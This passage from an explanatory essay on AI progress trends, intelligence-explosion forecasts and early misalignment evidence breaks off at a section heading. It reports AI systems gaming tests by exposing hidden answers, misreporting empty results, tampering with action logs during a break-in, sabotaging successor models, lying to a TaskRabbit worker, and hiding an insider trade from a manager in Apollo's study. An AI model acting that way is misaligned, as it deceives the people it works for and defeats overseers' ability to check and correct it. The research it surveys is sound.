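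Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of lines did best across all three, with a jump when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and progress two to three times faster afterwards. A single line did best on WeirdML. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a change.

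The result only weakly favours one switch to a faster exponential over a doubling time that keeps shrinking, because several accelerating curves did nearly as well and Epoch says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. These curves differ little over six months but enormously over three years. Lewis's objection also applies, since stretching a scale can put a bend in a straight line. Finding the bend on three scales makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better.

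### Trouble at the top of the scale

METR's measurements are least reliable for the strongest models, which matter most to the argument about risk. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people completing only five of these. The other 26 times are estimates. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, METR has little data for fitting the part of the curve where success falls as tasks get longer, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

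By June 2026, METR could not put an upper limit on the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had. METR judged the improvement to be roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic. METR also saw the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

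Cheating also makes a model's horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for cheating, but counting them all as failures could hide an ability to do the task honestly. A developer whose models cheat more could therefore seem to be progressing faster or slower than it is.

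The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing the tasks.

METR's next revision, in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),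 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of their title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Benchmarks and real work

A person may reject work that passes an automatic test. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

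In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a more realistic test. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues treat this as a failure because an employee would have to redo such work.

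One of the mistakes came in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then reported the empty answers as an important finding about those models. The code worked, but GPT-6 Astra misjudged what the result meant.

Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch repeated the exercise with six models in November, none of which met its standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ greatly in how well they do useful work. However, the test is biased against AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and models will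 keep failing a test that drops the tasks they have mastered.

AI agents are quickly getting better at freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real paid projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. When it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for the new model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Performance on real work was far behind benchmark scores at the start of 2026, but much of that gap had closed by November.

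Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance in practice is growing. He converted scores on the Epoch index into time horizons and compared them with data OpenAI and Google have published on what their agents achieve inside the companies. At 80% success, the conversion gave the best model available on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

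Failures unrelated to a task's length can greatly shorten horizons at 80% success. Suppose that 15% of real assignments are impossible for such reasons, such as a missing file. To succeed at 80% of all assignments, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On Todd's figures for Opus 4.6, that would cut its 80% horizon from an hour to about four minutes, but only halve its 50% horizon, from 14 hours to 7. These failures hurt a company that hands work to an agent, whatever their cause, but they are poor evidence that the model can't do long tasks.

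OpenAI's figures also show fast improvement. According to its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. This puts their 50% horizon on the company's real research at around two or three hours, far below what the benchmarks suggest. The figures also suggest that performance on real work improves as benchmark performance does, but after a delay, though two dates are too few to estimate a growth rate.

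### How past forecasts have fared

In July 2025 Brookings said that language models showed "no signs of the exponential improvements characteristic of 2022 and 2023". It cited the modest gains of GPT-4.5 and a belief in the industry that training on more data with more computing power now brought diminishing returns. METR, by contrast, found that the longest time horizon rose from about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to more than five for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and to about 12 for Opus 4.6 three months later. Brookings also said that the gains from newer methods were largely confined to science, mathematics, logic and coding. This claim has better support, as METR and Epoch still see the pattern in a milder form.

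Some people had expected faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

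Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too low. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was halfway to her central figure. By March she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to check. Extending the seven-month trend would have given a forecast of slightly less than 20 hours.

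Todd scored a much larger set of predictions, covering 18 months of forecasts, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, but models reached 94% by September.

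This record is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that progress will soon stall. It gives less support to the most aggressive forecasts, because one unexpected success, the training of reasoning models, could have made hundreds of forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue too low at once. People also tend to forecast things they can score later, which are often things companies can train models to do.

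### How far anyone can extend the trend

Brookings also argued, correctly, that exponential growth in a finite system can't last for ever, but this doesn't tell us when the growth will end. METR finds that an exponential fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

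Suppose two quantities start at 1 and double every year at first, but one eventually levels off at 1,000 and the other at a million. After five years they stand at 31 and 32, far too close to tell apart with errors as large as METR's, so a careful observer could not yet know which ceiling applied. After ten years they stand at 506 and 1,023.

Which of these futures is more likely depends on what has been driving the growth. If reasoning models caused the recent speed-up, part of it may come from companies devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. That share can't exceed 100%, so growth from this source would eventually slow to the pace at which companies buy chips and find better methods. Todd mentions an opposing argument that a model able to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months, in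 which case the horizon could grow ever faster. A commenter on Todd's article objected that junior programmers who can finish a task lasting weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years.

AI may also be speeding up the research behind the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays METR's estimate that AI ability at Anthropic has recently advanced about twice as fast as before. If so, a curve fitted to models that people built mostly by themselves would poorly predict the ability of models that AI systems help to build.

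## Could AI that does AI research turn steady growth into an explosion?

The trends in AI ability come mostly from years when people did the research and AI systems helped. Once AI systems do much of the research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. This might cause an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how this would work and what evidence there is for it. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

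The mechanism is a modern version of I. J. Good's. AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, code, data and methods in an AI system. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

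Automated AI researchers could far outnumber human ones. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On a test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the time a person would take for a day's work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and it leaves no computing power for paying customers.

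A huge AI workforce would speed up research, but progress might not keep accelerating. If each discovery makes the next one much harder to find, progress jumps and then slows again. An explosion requires the workforce to grow faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

### The condition for an explosion

Chan and colleagues express this with an equation that economists use to study innovation. Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, and L the amount of research labour it has. Then

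dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. λ sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software gets better.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If the company makes its software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives the growth rate of A as

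(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate when r equals 1, and fades when r is below 1.

Take β = 1 and r = 1.5, so that λ is also 1.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how fast software has been making training more efficient, the following ones take 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 months. Small differences in r soon lead to very different futures:

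| r (with β = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for A to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 10.3 months | About 11 years |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | Just under 4 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 1.1 months | About 15 months |

Taken literally, the equation has A reaching infinity after 15.4 months in the last row, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The equation is therefore more useful for predicting whether progress would start to accelerate than where it would end.

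It also assumes that AI can do all of the research, that shortages of chips and data don't slow the research, and that labour grows in proportion to software quality. The last assumption is reasonable when better software lets a company run more copies of the same researcher, but many improvements produce a more capable researcher instead. Nobody knows how many mediocre researchers are worth one brilliant one. If no number of them would be enough, gains in ability would add more to the workforce than the equation assumes.

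### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r come from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, which used historical data from three subfields of AI research. They measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, and compared the growth in that number with the progress that followed. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

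The 90% intervals around these figures are very wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7, and from 1.1 to 3.2 for the three subfields. Only the last lies entirely above 1, so the data for the other two subfields are consistent with progress that fades.

The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied, and some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have depended on it. Suppose labour and computing power grew at the same rate, and half the apparent effect of labour was due to computing power. Then λ would be 0.70 instead of 1.40, and r would be about 0.7. That would rule out an explosion that had looked likely, at least until the company got more chips.

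On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, and counting them could raise r. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction, since a narrow definition of a subfield leaves out useful work from neighbouring ones and a broad definition includes people who contributed nothing. Economists have also tested this kind of equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an explosion would be. The estimates are good reason not to be sure that r is below 1, but they fall well short of showing that it is above 1.

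### What might stop the loop

r already includes diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, people have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress, and AI research should be no exception. But an automated workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at full automation, current improvements in efficiency would expand it 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

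The other obstacles lie outside the equation, and limited computing power is probably the most serious. Researchers must test new training methods, and millions of automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have far more ideas than they could test. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu in which the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

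Experiments may not need to grow that much. Researchers can already use very small models to predict some aspects of how large ones will perform, and automated researchers might get better at it. But small experiments can be misleading. The Transformer brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of computing power and relatively small gains in runs that use little, so a researcher limited to small tests could have badly underestimated it. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want companies to release more data.

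Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to provide useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. Much AI research offers similar feedback, since an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. Biology offers much less, because experiments are slow, costly and noisy. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at software well before they are superhuman at medicine.

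Some research tasks may resist automation, and they would limit overall progress just as slow clinical trials limit the gains from faster drug discovery. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes only ten times faster. Theoretical work by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and others shows that an explosion could still happen if automation of both software and hardware research advanced quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard, or how much they will matter. Choosing a worthwhile question may remain hard because it has no quick test of success.

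Training a leading model can take three months or more, which would allow at most four generations a year if each had to wait for the last. A company could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the initial training. A fourfold gain in efficiency would cut three months to just over three weeks for a model of the same ability, but training a stronger model would use up some of the time saved. There is no direct evidence on how much delay either approach could avoid.

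Ege Erdil forecasts slower progress mainly because of limits on chips and data, and this evidence does not refute him. Chan and colleagues conclude only that an explosion is consistent with what researchers know. They think productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, but are probably getting close.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside examination of whether the feedback loop has started. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and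 AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on how METR analyses it:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
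|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years of progress in one. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the wider comparison a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

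A larger model could cause a single jump in the scores, after which progress would return to its old pace, whereas a feedback loop should make the later scores rise more steeply. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could support the case for a single jump when Mythos arrived, but that its unreleased models rule this out. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

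METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

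Outsiders can't check most of this because, according to METR, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone worried about a race, but it leaves the public with only benchmark scores and METR's account. The scores make it likely that progress has sped up, but they give much weaker support to a full doubling and hardly any to the 80%.

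METR discloses other limits on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that the company can plausibly attribute to AI. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of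 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much of the research AI is doing

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms originally contributed two thirds of the total, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

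Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of progress depends on the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much labour, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

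The agreement between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much a tool has sped them up and Cotra's calculation could easily have given 5 or 20. An earlier estimate was based on code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher produced, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

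Data on individual tasks are less dramatic. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided when to deploy a system.

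In November, OpenAI reported that agents working unaided succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, but the rate varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

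An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its mistakes are easy to spot, but it can't replace the researcher. If a project consisted of three such tasks in a row, and the agent had an independent 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project without help only about 10% of the time. OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, but they also show that a company still needs people to supervise the work.

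They also count against the idea that full automation is coming as fast as benchmarks suggest. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and people may give agents harder work as the agents improve. But a loop without human researchers would need high reliability, which is where the agents lag furthest behind.

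In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence in the Anthropic assessment that AI will fully automate its own research sooner than expected, but only moderate support for the claim that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views about that bottleneck. The bottleneck could still appear later, when labour has grown by a factor of 1,000 instead of ten. Davidson, a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper, calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

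That distinction is important because METR measured progress, not r, at a company where people still do some of the essential work and the supply of chips is still growing. A doubled rate of progress could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain from automating the easier half of the job.

### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Its *AI 2027* scenario had set the explosion in 2027, but the group's members had since come to expect it later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) return to the original date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team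 without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

These estimates are much higher than Erdil's and broadly similar to Paul Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. They are also a large change for the group. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

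METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues combined its estimate that progress had doubled in speed with its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

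They then extended the trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of how quickly AI is gaining "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, puts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Projecting how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and projecting its employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group also looked at only the runs of its forecasting model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of these runs reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, but that date moved later when the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May.

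The agreement among these methods is weaker support than it seems, because several rely on information from one company and none can test whether that company's progress will hit a bottleneck. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, because applying the same 80% share on a logarithmic scale to the range METR considers plausible gives values from 1.2 to 2.4.

The February date deserves particular caution because a model that considered something very unlikely before it happened may be badly wrong, and discarding the runs that failed to predict it doesn't fix the remaining ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned that there might be mistakes, though they doubted any would change the main result.

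AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. We should expect frequent revisions from people who respond to evidence, but these revisions also show how far one new report can move a forecast. We can reasonably take the possibility of automated AI research in 2027 seriously and still plan for it to take several years longer.

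### How an explosion would raise the risk

An explosion would leave people less time to react. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new system thoroughly. If progress ran ten times faster than today, the company's newest system would be 30 months of progress at today's pace ahead of the tested one by the time the tests finished, which is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The company could wait for the results before going further, but it would lose the speed that made automation attractive, and a competitor might not wait.

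Governments and other institutions would have the same problem, and AI could not always help them catch up. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. Computer security is more hopeful, because defenders could also work at the speed of AI.

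Even a short explosion could be dangerous, including one that a lack of computing power eventually stopped. If r started at 1.5 and fell below 1 after five doublings, the company's software would become 32 times as efficient in less than 13 months, compared with about seven times at a steady pace.

Human oversight would also weaken. Researchers notice many problems because they write the code, run the experiments and see odd results. If AI systems do that work, people lose the opportunity to notice mistakes and, over time, the expertise to recognise them. Other AI systems could watch the research, but nobody yet knows how to make such oversight reliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to tamper with the records of their actions, which an overseer would need.

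Finally, a flaw in one system could pass to its successors. For example, an automated researcher that has learned to make test results look good might also write the next model's training tasks, grade its answers and run its safety tests. Without planning to, it may reward the same habit in the new model and then fail to report it. The new model would do the same for its own successor, and after several generations people might have no sound system left to compare new ones with.

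A system could also do this on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems might "poison" the development of their successors. A system that tried to pass on its own goals would need a reliable way to put a chosen goal into a neural network, which is the same difficulty MIRI describes for human developers. Sabotage would be easier, because the system would only have to stop people from instilling the goals they wanted.

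## Why a misaligned system of GPT-4's ability was already a concern

Researchers were worried about misaligned systems years before anyone could hand AI research over to them. Their usual reference point was GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it.

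The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, which governments would impose if companies did not agree to one quickly. Companies would have spent the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, but no leading company paused. The signatories' main complaint was that laboratories were racing to build systems nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that people could go on using systems already on the market.

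Few people thought GPT-4 itself could take over. The philosopher Leonard Dung wrote in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023) that ChatGPT was not going to wipe out humanity. GPT-4 is also far behind today's best models. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release, and the record is now 174. GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes, while the best models of 2026 have horizons of many hours.

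A misaligned system of GPT-4's ability was already a concern for four reasons. The company deploying it would expose millions of users to any flaw it had. The system could deceive people, or help them do harm, without being superhuman. Its failures suggested that training does not reliably give a system the intended goals. Developers might also build a stronger system before anyone understood what was wrong with this one.

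### One flaw, millions of copies

A chatbot's users all talk to the same neural network, so one flaw can affect any of them, whereas a careless doctor harms only that doctor's patients. Murray (2023) reports that more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. If each of them had one conversation a day, and a flaw appeared in one conversation in 10,000, there would be 10,000 bad conversations every day. Yet a team that tried 1,000 conversations before release would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the flaw.

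Copies of one model also make the same mistakes at the same time, so they would not correct one another as analysts with different blind spots partly would. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, the *GPT-4 System Card*, gives the example of several banks that all rely on the model when they think about economic risks. OpenAI also warned that false statements can become more dangerous as a model becomes more accurate, because people stop checking its answers.

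Sharing one network also has an advantage, because once OpenAI finds a flaw, it can correct the model for every user. A hospital can't correct all its doctors at once. The greater danger came from flaws that nobody had noticed, though even those would mostly cause harm that people could contain. Stix and colleagues call this kind of harm "deviation".

### What GPT-4 could do by itself

OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before its release. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran the tests most relevant to loss of control. ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could keep itself running on the internet without human help.

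ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass jobs to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. It also tested individual tasks, such as tricking a particular person with a fake message, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

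This was reassuring about the versions ARC tested, but they were early versions that ARC could not fine-tune (train further for the task). The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune the model and test the final version.

In a crude test a month after GPT-4's launch, a developer used the model to run an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons, recruited other AI systems and wrote tweets to influence people, but it could not achieve its goal.

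ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes in detail the best-known episode from ARC's tests, in which GPT-4 lied. The evaluators told GPT-4 to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker was supposed to open an account for GPT-4 with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The evaluators gave GPT-4 a false name, Mary Brown, and a researcher carried out its browsing commands by hand.

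When a CAPTCHA stopped GPT-4 from logging in to the new account, it planned to give the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and, when given a second, jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker sent the answer, but the puzzle had timed out.

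The evaluators had supplied the plan, the false name and a crucial hint, and the login still failed, so retellings in which a machine outwitted a human are exaggerated. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, and the worker went on helping. Deceiving a stranger in a chat takes only ordinary ability, and it could let a system get people to do what it can't do itself.

Helping someone else do harm can take even less ability. OpenAI's security testers found that GPT-4, given background knowledge about a target, could draft realistic phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Another tester connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found alternative compounds for sale, and the tester ordered one and received it at home. The example was harmless, but OpenAI noted that someone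 could start from a dangerous compound instead.

These are examples of misuse. They also involve misalignment when a system fails to refuse requests that its developers meant it to refuse. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse many harmful requests, but admitted that the safeguards were still brittle in some cases.

### A trading agent that hid its reasons

Later in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4 would deceive the people it worked for. They made it an autonomous stock trader in a simulated company and pressured it to perform well. It then received an inside tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, although it knew that the company's management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and OpenAI had trained it to be honest.

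This experiment is more relevant to loss of control than the TaskRabbit lie, because GPT-4 deceived its own overseer. A company that supervised the agent by reading its reports would have seen an ordinary trade. The researchers detected the deception because they could also read the model's reasoning.

The experiment can't show how often this would happen in normal use, since the researchers designed the scenario to make cheating tempting and no real money was involved. GPT-4 may also have been continuing a familiar story, as its training text must include many traders who cheat and cover it up. A real manager would still have reason to worry, but this possibility matters for forecasts of takeover because a model can play a dishonest trader when the scenario suggests one without having any lasting goal, and it may behave quite differently in the next scenario.

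### Hostile answers from insecure code

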